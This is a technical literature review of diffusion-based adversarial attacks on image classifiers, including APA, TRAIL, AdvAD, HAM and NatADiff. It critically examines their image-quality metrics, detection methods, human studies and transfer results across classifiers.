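Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, describe an attack on a particular photograph as having two conflicting aims, keeping the image similar to the photograph and fooling the classifier. If the attack maximises a weighted sum of scores for these aims, spoiling the image can be the easiest way to raise the total. They call this reward hacking, a term from reinforcement learning for scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

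Their attack, APA (Adversary Preferences Alignment), pursues the two aims one after the other. The first stage adapts the diffusion model to the photograph using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and adds a small trainable correction to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two narrow matrices. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, a correction of rank 4 needs only 8,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. APA trains the corrections $\Delta\theta$ with the ordinary denoising objective, but on a single latent $z_0$:

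$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(z_t,t,C)\big\|^2$$

Training always adds noise to the same photograph, so the adapted network learns to return disturbed latents to that photograph. A perfect denoiser for this one-image data set would defeat the attack by erasing every perturbation, including changes along the original manifold that the attacker wants to keep. APA therefore relies on an incomplete fit. Jiang and colleagues decided against retraining the whole network because that would be slow and could make it less able to generate other images.

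In the second stage, APA keeps the adapted weights fixed and perturbs the fully inverted latent much as ACA does, with ten signed updates of 0.04. This stage has no penalty for changing the picture. Its cap of 0.4 on the change to each number in the latent has no effect, because ten updates of 0.04 can't exceed it, whereas ACA caps the change at 0.1. Even so, the version of APA that uses ACA's skip gradient produced images closer to the originals, with an LPIPS of 0.25 compared with 0.37 for ACA.

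APA also applies a classifier gradient during the last ten denoising steps. To avoid giving the classifier a noisy or blurry picture, it blends the denoised estimate with the photograph's own latent:

$$z^{\text{in}}_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;z_0 + \big(1-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\big)\,\hat z_0$$

In the 50-step version, the original photograph and the image the attack is generating have nearly equal weights when this guidance begins, and the photograph's weight then falls towards zero. The early gradients therefore partly reflect how to fool the classifier on the photograph rather than on the generated image.

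Small adversarial changes to the starting latent altered the picture badly without the first-stage LoRA adaptation and much less with it, though Jiang and colleagues show this only in examples. Regenerating the photographs with LoRA but no attack raised the average misclassification rate only from 6.8% to 7.6%, so the adaptation itself does little to fool classifiers.

The most direct test replaced LoRA with a penalty on changes to the finished latent. A heavier penalty kept the images more similar to the originals but lowered the success rate, while the two-stage version achieved better combinations of similarity and success. This is good evidence that LoRA helps, but weaker evidence that separating the stages matters, because the comparison removed LoRA and merged the stages at the same time. Running the second stage with both LoRA and the penalty would help separate the two effects. The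 trade-off between similarity and success also doesn't by itself show reward hacking, since any two conflicting aims would produce a trade-off.

Some of the apparent conflict may come from inaccurate gradients. Replacing APA's skip gradient over 50 steps with exact backpropagation through a ten-step schedule raised average success against classifiers other than the surrogate from 75.3% to 88.0%, and slightly improved LPIPS, to 0.23. InSUR's previews also improved both the attack and the images.

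Perturbing the prompt's embedding instead of the latent kept the images closest to the originals, with an LPIPS of 0.09, and the attack still succeeded 62.1% of the time. DiffAttack's earlier test of the same idea failed against most other classifiers, so attacking through the prompt may work better than that test suggested.

### Retraining the model to attack

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, worry about the opposite problem, that an image can follow the diffusion model's distribution too closely to fool a classifier. (They are not the team behind Diff-PGD.) Their argument starts with older attacks, which penalise the size of a perturbation $\delta$. Minimising

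$$-\log p_f(y_a\mid x+\delta)+\lambda\|\delta\|$$

is equivalent to maximising $p_f(y_a\mid x+\delta)\,e^{-\lambda\|\delta\|}$. The second factor acts as a prior, a statement of which perturbations are likely before the classifier has any say. It favours small perturbations regardless of what they look like, so the attack relies on peculiarities of the surrogate.

A diffusion model provides a better-informed prior, but that prior describes ordinary images. Drawing on earlier theory, Xue and colleagues say an ideal adversarial image should also contain "a dense mixture of robust features", meaning patterns that many classifiers use. An unmodified diffusion model may not put enough of these patterns in its images.

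ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that fool many classifiers, so this claim is too strong if read literally. Such images are rare in the natural distribution, though, and there may be none close to a given photograph. An attack that must stay close to one photograph may therefore have to leave the natural distribution to succeed. NatADiff can search more of the distribution because it generates its own image.

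TRAIL retrains the noise-prediction network for each photograph. In each of 100 rounds, it adds noise to the photograph, denoises it to get a new image $\hat x$, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce

$$\alpha\,\log p_f(y\mid \hat x) + \frac{\beta}{N}\,\|\hat x-x\|$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights and $N$ is the number of pixels. The first term falls as the classifier becomes less confident in the true label, and the second keeps the result close to the photograph. To save memory, TRAIL denoises to a randomly chosen step without storing gradients, jumps from there to the denoised estimate and backpropagates through that single prediction. After the last round, the adapted network generates the adversarial image, with the gradient of the same objective guiding each step.

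APA and TRAIL both adapt the diffusion model to one photograph. APA trains it only to reproduce the photograph, while TRAIL also trains it to fool the classifier at the same time, the kind of joint objective that Jiang and colleagues warn against. Neither paper compares its method with the other's.

Retraining also moves the learned manifold. An image on the adapted model's manifold may lie off the original's, so TRAIL relies on the distance term and the small size of the weight changes to keep its images natural. TRAIL transferred better than DiffAttack in most tests, but the main experiments can't show whether retraining was responsible because they don't include a run with guidance and frozen weights.

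### Staying near the photograph without a generative network

Generative attacks sometimes leave unnatural textures or change an image's content, especially in complicated scenes. To avoid this, AdvAD, a 2024 attack, uses the arithmetic of diffusion without a diffusion network and aims to make the perturbation as small as possible.

The attacker adds noise $\epsilon$ to the photograph $x$ and remembers it. No network then has to predict the noise, and DDIM steps that use the remembered noise lead exactly back to $x$. AdvAD uses the attacked classifier's gradient to change the noise slightly at each step, from $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon+\delta_t$. Adding up the steps gives the finished image:

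$$x_{\text{adv}} = x-\sum_{t=1}^{T}(q_t-q_{t-1})\,\delta_t$$

where $q_t$ is the ratio of noise to signal and $q_0 = 0$. The original noise cancels completely. What remains is the photograph plus a weighted sum of small pushes, and AdvAD also limits how far each pixel can move.

AdvAD doesn't use a network, so prediction errors can't accumulate from step to step. But nothing removes the part of the classifier's gradient that points off the manifold, which was nearly all of the gradient in the face classifiers that Peng and colleagues measured. AdvAD's images stay close to the manifold because the original photograph is close to it and the perturbation is small. AdvAD is designed to produce the imperceptible perturbations that NatADiff is designed to avoid.

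### Starting late

Attacks that do use a diffusion network can limit the damage by delaying their adversarial changes until much of the image has formed. The length of the delay varies widely. The last column of the table assumes Stable Diffusion's usual noise schedule and clean latents with a variance of 1.

| Attack | Start of classifier guidance | Approximate timestep out of 1,000 | Noise as a share of the latent's variance |
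|---|---|---|---|
| NatADiff | timestep 700 | 700 | 92% |
| HAM | step 12 of 30 | 400 | 57% |
| DiffAttack | step 5 of 20 | 250 | 33% |
| APA, 50-step version (guidance during denoising) | step 10 of 50 | 200 | 25% |
| TRAIL | step 8 of 80 | 100 | 10% |

Waiting until later denoising steps gives a more useful gradient because the denoised estimate is less blurry by then. It also preserves the layout of the photograph and leaves fewer steps for errors to build up. For HAM, Wang and colleagues also cite reduced computation, which they attribute to skipping the cross-attention layers.

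The price is a weaker attack. When Jiang and colleagues guided more of APA's denoising steps, success rose, but the images got worse and took longer to make. Xue and colleagues found the same trade-off in TRAIL by varying the amount of added noise from 2 to 10 steps. They also prove that, with probability at least $1-\eta$, the regenerated latent $\hat z$ satisfies

$$\|z-\hat z\|^2 \le \sigma^2\Big(C\sigma^2+d+2\sqrt{d\,\ln(1/\eta)}+2\ln(1/\eta)\Big)$$

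where $z$ is the original latent, $d$ is the number of values in it, $\sigma$ is the noise level and $C$ is an assumed limit on the size of the network's predictions. For 16,384 values and 99% probability, the last two terms add only about 3% to $d$, so the limit depends mainly on the noise level. It allows larger changes at higher noise without showing that they happen, but the measured similarity to the originals did fall.

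Starting an attack late in denoising also limits what it can change. An attack that begins at timestep 100 can alter the texture of a shark's skin, but it can't move the shark from the sea to a beach. NatADiff partly avoids this limit because it delays only the classifier gradient, which starts at timestep 700. It applies the combined prompt from the first denoising step, so features of the wrong class can influence the layout before the classifier has any effect.

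In their experiments with AdvDiff's form of guidance, Collins and colleagues applied the gradient only from timestep 200 onwards. This complicates their case against plain classifier gradients. In one of their examples, the guidance barely changed the image. If that example used the same setting, the late start may explain the small change at least as well as a nearby pocket of adversarial images does.

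## What the corrections do to image quality

On the usual quality measures, HAM's images score slightly better than those of earlier diffusion-based attacks, but most of the improvement over its own uncorrected version comes from removing the prompt. Its lead over DiffAttack is also small enough that flaws in the measures could affect the comparison.

Wang and colleagues used the ImageNet-Compatible set, a standard collection of 1,000 labelled photographs. They ran each attack with four surrogates and averaged every score over five runs. The other attacks they tested include two that recolour the photograph (cAdv and NCF) and two that are pixel-bounded (DIM and TIM). Each cell below gives FID, then LPIPS.

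| Attack | ResNet-50 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM | 61.9 / 0.197 | 63.0 / 0.206 | 64.7 / 0.204 | 64.6 / 0.202 |
| DiffAttack | 62.9 / 0.237 | 64.1 / 0.240 | 62.2 / 0.219 | 65.8 / 0.239 |
| ACA | 71.2 / 0.725 | 69.2 / 0.724 | 70.3 / 0.713 | 68.6 / 0.731 |
| cAdv | 64.3 / 0.159 | 65.5 / 0.174 | 61.9 / 0.136 | 63.4 / 0.146 |
| NCF | 72.4 / 0.416 | 71.4 / 0.417 | 67.7 / 0.375 | 66.6 / 0.374 |
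| DIM | 77.4 / 0.411 | 75.5 / 0.412 | 79.1 / 0.392 | 66.1 / 0.378 |
| TIM | 82.2 / 0.299 | 84.0 / 0.306 | 72.4 / 0.289 | 67.1 / 0.304 |

The FID improvement of 1.0 to 1.2 that Wang and colleagues report for HAM holds with three of the four surrogates, but with Inception-v3 HAM's FID is 2.5 worse than DiffAttack's. Averaged over all four, FID is 63.6 for HAM and 63.8 for both DiffAttack and cAdv. HAM's LPIPS advantage over DiffAttack is more consistent, at 7% to 17%, but cAdv has the lowest LPIPS of the three with every surrogate.

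An attack can also score well on image quality by changing the image very little. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, HAM fooled that classifier 98% of the time, compared with 75% for DiffAttack and 25% for cAdv. A fairer test would tune the attacks to the same success rate before comparing their images. Wang and colleagues varied the size of HAM's first push but ran the other attacks at their recommended settings.

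### Which parts of HAM improve the images

In HAM's ablation, removing the prompt accounts for 6.8 of the 7.8-point improvement in FID. The parts that deal directly with drift (momentum, projection and matching) account for only 1.0. Even that is a good result, because they also made the attack stronger, and stronger attacks usually damage images more.

The uncorrected stepwise attack, which still used a prompt, had an FID of 69.7, worse than the 62.9 of DiffAttack, which perturbs a single latent. This fits the claim that errors from repeated pushes compound, but HAM also starts from a noisier latent than DiffAttack, which could also explain the gap. A noisier start badly damaged DiffAttack's images even without repeated pushes. ACA also perturbs a single latent, and its FID of 71.2 was worse than the uncorrected stepwise attack's.

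The stepwise attack matches DiffAttack's FID of 62.9 when it runs without the prompt, projection or matching. If the 12 uncorrected pushes were compounding badly, its FID should have been worse. The most direct test would start both kinds of attack from the same latent and compare one large push with 12 smaller ones with the same total effect on the classifier.

### Why real photographs score 57.8

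The unaltered photographs have an FID of 57.8, whereas a set identical to the reference would score 0. Wang and colleagues don't name their reference set in the main paper, but it is probably ImageNet's validation set. Collins and colleagues compared unaltered photographs from the ImageNet-Compatible set with that validation set and measured almost the same FID, 58.0.

Much of this score comes from having too few images. For two sets whose 2,048 Inception features have means $\mu$ and $\nu$ and covariances $A$ and $B$, FID is

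$$\|\mu-\nu\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}(A) + \operatorname{Tr}(B) - 2\operatorname{Tr}\big((A^{1/2}BA^{1/2})^{1/2}\big)$$

Suppose the reference features had a variance of 1 in every direction. The part of the formula that involves covariances would then reduce to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{2048}\big(1-\sqrt{b_i}\big)^2$$

where $b_i$ is the variance of the other set along its $i$-th principal direction. A set of 1,000 images can vary in at most 999 directions, so at least 1,049 of the $b_i$ are zero, and each adds 1 to the score however natural the images are. Real features vary much more in some directions than in others, which is why the actual floor is far lower.

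*Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the ACA team) derives how fast this bias shrinks. For normally distributed features and a known reference, the worst-case bias is proportional to $d^2/n$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of images. By that formula, 1,000 images give 50 times the bias of the usual 50,000. In some of the paper's tests on ImageNet generators, the ordinary estimate was still noticeably too high with 300,000 images.

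The bias in an FID estimate depends on the images, so it need not cancel when two attacks are compared. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) describes two image generators of identical design whose ranking reversed as the number of images changed. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) constructs cases in which the estimate usually ranks two distributions in the wrong order, and proves that no unbiased estimator of FID exists.

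HAM and DiffAttack alter the same photographs, so their biases should be more alike than those of two unrelated generators. But a difference of 1.0 is under 2% of the floor, so even a small mismatch between the biases could produce it. Averaging over five runs doesn't remove the mismatch, because each run attacks the same 1,000 photographs.

The usual remedy is to compute FID for several set sizes and extrapolate to an infinite set, but this works poorly for small sets. In a test on medical images, *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) found that extrapolating from 150 images closed only 36% of the gap to the score from the full sample. Chen and colleagues' bound on the bias after extrapolation is proportional to $d^3/n^2$, which is $d/n$ times the ordinary bound. So, ignoring constant factors, extrapolation helps only when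 there are more images ($n$) than features ($d$). Attacking more photographs would work better.

### The same attacks in other papers

Other researchers have measured HAM's rivals with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Wang and Cullina report one set of figures in *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, which presents AdvDiffEdit, an attack whose only feedback is whether each attempt fooled the classifier.

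| Attack | FID, Wang and colleagues | FID, Wang and Cullina | FID, Collins and colleagues | LPIPS, Wang and colleagues | LPIPS, Wang and Cullina |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACA | 71.2 | 63.4 | 65.0 | 0.725 | 0.137 |
| DiffAttack | 62.9 | 62.2 | 64.1 | 0.237 | 0.127 |
| NCF | 72.4 | 70.9 | 69.7 | 0.416 | 0.383 |

DiffAttack has a lower FID than ACA in all three papers, by 8.3 points in one and about 1 in the others. Some of the variation may come from software. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes work by Parmar and colleagues showing that choices such as how to resize the images can change FID scores vastly. Wang and Cullina say they measured FID against the original photographs. If they used only the 1,000 originals as the reference, an unaltered set would score 0, and their figures would not be comparable with the others.

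Software is a less likely explanation for the LPIPS figures. A different version of LPIPS should change the scores of all three attacks, but the two groups' scores for NCF are close, while their scores for ACA differ by a factor of five. The groups probably generated quite different images with ACA. Jiang and colleagues, who developed APA, got a third LPIPS score for ACA, 0.37. HAM's lead over ACA therefore depends heavily on whose version of ACA one uses.

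### Fooling the network behind the measure

FID relies on a classifier, Inception, so an attack that fools Inception might also distort FID. *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) shows that the distortion can be large. The researchers changed each pixel of the ImageNet photographs by at most 1% of the brightness range, choosing the changes to move Inception's features as far as possible. The photographs looked the same, but their FID rose from 0 to about 7,900. The researchers also optimised random noise until its features matched those of real photographs. The result still looked like noise but had an FID of 1.05.

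Those perturbations targeted the features directly. An ordinary attack targets the label instead, but changing labels may be enough to move FID. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) lowered the FID of generated images by selecting a sample whose predicted classes occurred about as often as in the real images. The pictures looked no better. In an example with faces from *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* (2023), the generator with the worse pictures got the better FID because the classes predicted for its images were closer to those predicted for the real photographs. An attack that moves many photographs into the wrong Inception classes could likewise raise FID without making any of them look less natural.

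HAM's results weakly support this. HAM and DIM fooled Inception-v3 most often when it was the surrogate, and both had their worst FID with it. But HAM's FID was only 0.1 higher with Inception-v3 than with Swin-B (64.7 against 64.6), and TIM, which also fooled Inception-v3 over 90% of the time, had a better FID with it than with ResNet-50 or MobileNet-v2. NatADiff's FID was nearly the same whether it attacked Inception-v3 or ResNet-50. HAM's FID was worse than DiffAttack's with Inception-v3, probably more because DiffAttack is a weaker attack there.

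Alfarra and colleagues made FID much harder to manipulate by replacing Inception with a version trained to resist adversarial perturbations. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Collins and colleagues report this version of FID. Computing it for HAM with all four surrogates would show whether the differences arise partly because the attacks fool Inception.

### LPIPS and distance from the manifold

An image can have a low LPIPS and still look unnatural. Wang and Cullina tested two pixel attacks, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJumpAttack, which search for an adversarial image by trial and error. These had the lowest LPIPS in the comparison, at 0.052 and 0.043, but by far the worst FID, at 126.0 and 115.0. Their perturbations often looked like grain. AdvDiffEdit changed the photographs more, with an LPIPS of 0.144, but had a lower FID, 68.2.

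HAM's lower LPIPS is therefore good evidence that it preserves photographs better than DiffAttack does, but much weaker evidence that its images lie nearer the manifold. Matching the latent's statistics to the original's should keep the adversarial image similar to the original even if it does nothing else for naturalness.

### NatADiff's scores

LPIPS needs an original photograph for comparison, and NatADiff has none, so Collins and colleagues report FID against both ImageNet's validation set and ImageNet-A. They also report the Inception Score, which is high when Inception confidently assigns each image to one class and the classes vary across the set. The untargeted version of NatADiff aims for a wrong class similar to the true one, while the targeted version aims for a random wrong class.

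| Surrogate | Version | FID, validation set | FID, ImageNet-A | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Untargeted | 51.4 | 95.9 | 43.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Targeted | 66.5 | 77.3 | 26.0 |
| Inception-v3 | Untargeted | 50.5 | 98.9 | 47.0 |
| Inception-v3 | Targeted | 66.6 | 78.2 | 27.7 |
| ViT-H | Untargeted | 53.9 | 96.2 | 31.9 |
| ViT-H | Targeted | 88.0 | 93.5 | 15.3 |
| None (clean photographs) | | 58.0 | 94.7 | 55.0 |

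The untargeted images have a better FID against the validation set than real photographs do, but that can't mean they look more real. Collins and colleagues generated 2,000 images in each run, while the clean set has 1,000, so NatADiff can reach a lower FID than the clean set can. For the same reason, the FID scores don't show that NatADiff makes better images than ACA or DiffAttack, which alter the clean set.

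The comparison with plain classifier guidance is fairer because it uses the same diffusion model and the same number of images. Plain guidance starts late and barely changes the images, so its scores of 48.5 to 51.0 should be close to those of the diffusion model without any attack. Untargeted NatADiff scores 1 to 5 points worse. Targeted NatADiff scores 16 to 18 points worse with ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, and almost 40 points worse with ViT-H. Borrowing features from an unrelated class therefore reduces image quality much more than borrowing them from a similar class.

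The FID of 88.0 for the targeted ViT-H images reflects their visible artefacts. NatADiff starts with a gradient strength of 100 for ViT-H, twice the value for ResNet-50, and adds 50 after each failed attempt. The untargeted version uses the same settings without a similar drop in quality, so the initial strength doesn't fully explain the artefacts. Harder targets may need more attempts, which would make the gradients much stronger.

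Collins and colleagues also report measures that score each image without any reference, including NIQE and BRISQUE, on which lower scores are better. NIQE does not reveal the problem with ViT-H. It gives the broken images 4.9, compared with 4.8 for the targeted ResNet-50 images and 4.6 for real photographs. BRISQUE rates most NatADiff images as better than the real photographs, with scores of about 12 compared with 18.1.

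A low FID against ImageNet-A is meant to show that images resemble natural adversarial examples. Targeted NatADiff scores 77.3 with ResNet-50, but DiffAttack and ACA, which are not designed to produce such examples, score 76.8 and 77.9. Collins and colleagues attribute these attacks' low scores to the clean photographs they alter, but this conflicts with their own table, where the clean photographs score 94.7.

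FID against ImageNet-A seems to track how Inception classifies the images. In the reported results, every image set with an Inception Score between 23 and 28 has an FID of 77 to 81, and every set with an Inception Score above 38 has an FID of at least 86. Anything that makes images harder for Inception to classify, including damage, might therefore move them closer to ImageNet-A, though the badly damaged ViT-H images did not move closer.

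### Passing images through a diffusion model

A more direct test uses a diffusion model to look for signs that an image is off the manifold. Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2024), in *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds*, inverted attacked and unattacked images to noise with DDIM, regenerated them, and trained an ordinary classifier to tell the two kinds of regenerated image apart. The idea is that inversion and regeneration will change off-manifold images differently and leave a recognisable pattern.

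Lorenz and colleagues' detector was right 93.2% of the time for PGD, the standard pixel-bounded attack, even when no pixel changed by more than 1/255 of the brightness range. For DiffAttack, the only diffusion-based attack in the study, it was right 99.9% of the time and missed no adversarial images. They call this compelling evidence that adversarial examples don't belong to the diffusion model's learned manifold.

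Padding may be a simpler explanation for the DiffAttack result. Those images came from a different version of ImageNet and measured 224 pixels a side, but the diffusion model needed 256, so Lorenz and colleagues added black pixels on the left and at the bottom. Cropping the test images back to 224 pixels around the centre would leave a black strip 16 pixels wide along those two edges. If the unattacked images didn't have the same padding, the detector could have reached 99.9% by detecting the strip.

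Even without the padding, DiffAttack's images have passed through Stable Diffusion's decoder, which may leave traces of its own. The method comes from research on detecting AI-generated pictures, so it could be picking up those traces instead of the attack. A suitable control would be to run clean photographs through DiffAttack's pipeline without the perturbation and use the results as the unattacked images.

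The detector's accuracy also depends on the number of DDIM steps. For the faint PGD attack, it was 53% with 250 steps, hardly better than guessing, and 96% with 2,000. More steps make inversion more accurate, as Song and colleagues found when they introduced DDIM, so the regenerated image is a closer copy of the input. The detector may simply have been finding the original perturbation preserved in that copy. Lorenz and colleagues varied the steps, the attacks and the image size, but they did not train a detector on images that had not been passed through the diffusion model.

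Their detector also worked poorly on kinds of attack missing from its training data, so it probably learned the traces of particular attacks rather than a general sign that an image is off the manifold.

The study predates HAM and NatADiff. HAM would be a good attack to test, because setting its pushes to zero produces matching images that go through the same inversion, attention layers and decoder without being attacked. If a detector could separate the attacked images from these, that would show that the perturbation itself leaves a trace. A detector trained on other attacks would show whether HAM leaves the same trace as they do.

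### Human judgements

Collins and colleagues asked 22 people to look at 60 NatADiff images each, drawn from 148 easily recognised classes. Participants saw the true class in 91% of cases, the attack's target class in 7%, and neither in 2%. This confirms that most of the images still show the true class, but it is little evidence that they look natural, because people can recognise a burger even when it is obviously artificial. The study also used only images made with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, so it left out the broken ones made with ViT-H.

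Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested naturalness with 346 participants, who first had to pass checks for colour blindness and comprehension. Participants rated how modified each image looked without being told which ones were real. An attack passes if the average ratings of its images and of real ones differ by at most a small tolerance:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]\,\big| \le \Delta$$

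where $R_H$ is the human rating, $x$ an original image, $x'$ its adversarial version and $\Delta$ is 0.2. Comparing ratings with those of the source photographs, instead of asking for perfect photorealism, allows for the poor lighting and low resolution of many ImageNet pictures.

All six attacks that Fazlija and colleagues tested, including three based on diffusion, failed to produce images that passed as unmodified. Working in a diffusion model's latent space was therefore not enough. Failing this test doesn't prove that an image is off the manifold, because people can also notice an odd colour or texture that is possible in a real photograph. An image that passes could still contain an imperceptible perturbation.

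Fazlija and colleagues criticise the papers on ACA and DiffAttack for relying only on automatic measures, which they say predict human perception poorly. The main HAM paper also relies on automatic measures, along with a few example pictures. HAM fits the *SCOOTER* procedure well because it alters existing photographs. NatADiff would need a modified version of the procedure, since the definition requires an original image for each adversarial one.

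## Whether images nearer the manifold transfer better and survive defences

HAM and NatADiff fool classifiers that weren't used to create the images more often than most competing attacks. Nearness to the manifold could explain this, but so could simpler causes. Some of the most transferable images in these tests also have visible defects.

### Why classifiers might share errors near natural images

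The argument goes back to Stutz, Hein and Schiele, who found in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2019) that ordinary adversarial perturbations take images off the data manifold. They also approximated the manifold with a generative model, searched along it, and found images that classifiers got wrong. They argued that these on-manifold errors are just generalisation errors, the kind a classifier makes on new photographs. Adding such images to the training data made classifiers more accurate.

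If different classifiers make the same generalisation errors, on-manifold attacks should transfer between them. The photographs in ImageNet-A fool many classifiers, which suggests that on-manifold attacks often do transfer. There are no training images off the manifold to make classifiers give the same outputs there.

Linear classifiers, which score an image $x$ by $w\cdot x$, show the effect most clearly. If the training images lie in an $l$-dimensional linear subspace of an $n$-dimensional space, each step of gradient descent adds multiples of those images to $w$, so training changes only the part of $w$ inside the subspace. The perpendicular part, $w_\perp$, keeps its random starting value. Two classifiers trained on the same data therefore end up with similar weights inside the subspace but unrelated weights outside it.

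A push along the first classifier's $w_\perp$ that changes its score by 1 typically changes the second's by only about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-l}}$$

which is roughly 0.003 for a 224 × 224 colour image. A push along the subspace changes both scores by similar amounts. Real networks aren't this independent, because networks with similar layers can respond alike even to patterns that never occur in photographs.

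### Anchoring a pixel attack

Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, turn the argument into a method for improving pixel-bounded attacks. They call it MABT (Manifold Anchored Bilevel Transfer). Before computing each gradient, MABT passes the perturbed image through an "anchor" $P$, an operation meant to remove changes that lead off the manifold:

$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi\Big(\delta_k + 0.006\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_{\delta}\,L\big(f(P(x+\delta_k)),\,y\big)\Big)$$

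Here $\Pi$ limits the change in each pixel value to 0.03, and $L$ is the surrogate's loss. The default anchor shrinks the image to 90% of its size and enlarges it again. After ten steps the attack returns $x+\delta$ without anchoring it. The anchor therefore influences which perturbation the attack finds but does not move the finished image onto the manifold.

MABT also learns a better starting perturbation. It makes three variants of the surrogate by fine-tuning it and adding random noise to its weights. In each of three rounds, it takes one anchored step and then adjusts the starting perturbation to raise the variants' average loss. A penalty discourages starting points whose perturbation falls well short of the best one nearby.

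Liu and colleagues combined MABT with seven existing attacks, each run alone and with each of three existing add-ons, making 28 combinations. They attacked 5,000 ImageNet photographs and tested the results on 12 target models. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, MABT raised the average success rate in all 28 cases. In the 16 cases of their main comparison, the average rose from 22.5% to 39.3%. The smallest gain, from 31.7% to 35.9%, came when MABT was combined with an attack that already resizes its images at random and an add-on that tunes the surrogate's weights.

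Anchoring accounts for only part of the gain in success. For plain PGD, the anchor alone raised success from 15.2% to 20.2%, the learned start alone to 20.0%, and both together to 28.6%. The learned start helps by varying the surrogate, which requires no assumption about a manifold.

The comparison of anchors tests the explanation more directly. All the rows below use PGD with the learned start.

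| Anchor | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 20.0 |
| DnCNN, a network trained to remove noise | 21.3 |
| OFA-S, a compact diffusion model | 25.4 |
| Filtering out high frequencies | 25.9 |
| Reducing the number of brightness levels | 28.6 |
| Shrinking and enlarging (default) | 28.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32.7 |
| Tiny-SD, a smaller version of Stable Diffusion | 33.1 |

The two best anchors are diffusion models, as expected from the manifold argument, though they take much more time and memory. The rest of the ranking fits the argument less well. Shrinking and enlarging an image requires almost no knowledge of natural images, but it did better than another diffusion model. The denoising network, trained on real photographs, hardly helped. Reducing the number of brightness levels worked as well as the default, although it can make a photograph less natural by leaving visible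 bands in a smooth sky.

Liu and colleagues describe the low-compute anchors as rough approximations of a true projection. But these operations also disrupt fine patterns, so the attack needs sturdier perturbations, which may transfer better whether or not they lie along the manifold. NatADiff's averaging over altered copies also improved transfer but worsened FID.

The paper reports larger changes in the target's internal features with MABT. These changes show how strongly the attack affects the target, but the paper doesn't measure distance from the manifold, so its results can't distinguish the two explanations.

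### HAM's lead over DiffAttack

Wang and colleagues report that HAM improves transfer by 10–20% over DiffAttack. These are relative gains, not percentage points, and the gains for individual surrogates range more widely. The success rates below are averages over nine target models, excluding the surrogate.

| Surrogate | HAM (%) | DiffAttack (%) | Gain in points | Relative gain | ACA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
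| ResNet-50 | 66.63 | 60.43 | 6.2 | 10% | 63.92 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 67.62 | 59.37 | 8.3 | 14% | 61.64 |
| Inception-v3 | 56.12 | 34.46 | 21.7 | 63% | 62.34 |
| Swin-B | 63.39 | 59.69 | 3.7 | 6% | 63.22 |

HAM's large gain over DiffAttack with Inception-v3 is mostly due to DiffAttack's poor result, as it often failed to fool even the surrogate. The results with ResNet-50 and MobileNet-v2 are better evidence. HAM fooled those surrogates slightly less often than DiffAttack did and changed the photographs less, but its images still transferred better, so a stronger attack on the surrogate or a larger visible change can't explain the better transfer.

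Sorting the target models by type shows where the advantage lies. These averages use the ResNet-50 results.

| Images | Three convolutional networks (%) | Four transformers (%) | Two MLP-Mixers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM | 75.8 | 60.2 | 65.7 |
| DiffAttack | 71.9 | 52.9 | 58.4 |
| ACA | 66.6 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| DIM | 76.7 | 24.5 | 40.4 |
| Unaltered photographs | 14.6 | 5.5 | 20.5 |

DIM's grainy, pixel-bounded images fool other convolutional networks as often as HAM's do. Similar networks evidently share many errors, even on images with obvious noise. On transformers, which process images differently, HAM succeeds more than twice as often as DIM. This supports a weaker form of the hypothesis, that being near the manifold matters mainly for transfer between dissimilar networks.

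In HAM's ablation, by contrast, removing the prompt improved the images but not transfer, and momentum alone, without the projection, could explain the later gain in transfer. Momentum also helps pixel attacks, which are not constrained to the manifold. In tests by Liu and colleagues, adding it to PGD raised average success from 15.2% to 23.4%.

### Images that change a lot

ACA is the main evidence against the simple hypothesis that images nearer the manifold transfer better. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it altered photographs far more than HAM did and had a worse FID with every surrogate. Yet it transferred better than HAM with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and almost as well with Swin-B. Averaged over the four surrogates, HAM succeeded 63.4% of the time and ACA 62.8%.

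ACA's success also depended little on which classifier it attacked. Its transfer rate stayed between 61.6% and 63.9%, and with Swin-B as the surrogate it fooled Swin-B itself only 73.8% of the time. An attack that exploited one classifier's weaknesses should show a larger gap between that classifier and the others, so many of ACA's images may fool classifiers just because they have changed so much. Running ACA with random perturbations of the same size would show how many of its successes need the classifier's gradient. ACA made much smaller changes in other researchers' tests, so its transfer rate may depend on the version used.

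NatADiff performed best in the comparison by Collins and colleagues. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, its untargeted version had an average success rate of 68.2%, against 52.9% for ACA and 47.2% for DiffAttack. Excluding ResNet-50 lowers these averages to 64.3%, 49.6% and 41.6%, so NatADiff's lead over ACA hardly changes. NatADiff's images also fooled adversarially trained versions of ResNet and Inception about 66% of the time, compared with less than 10% for PGD.

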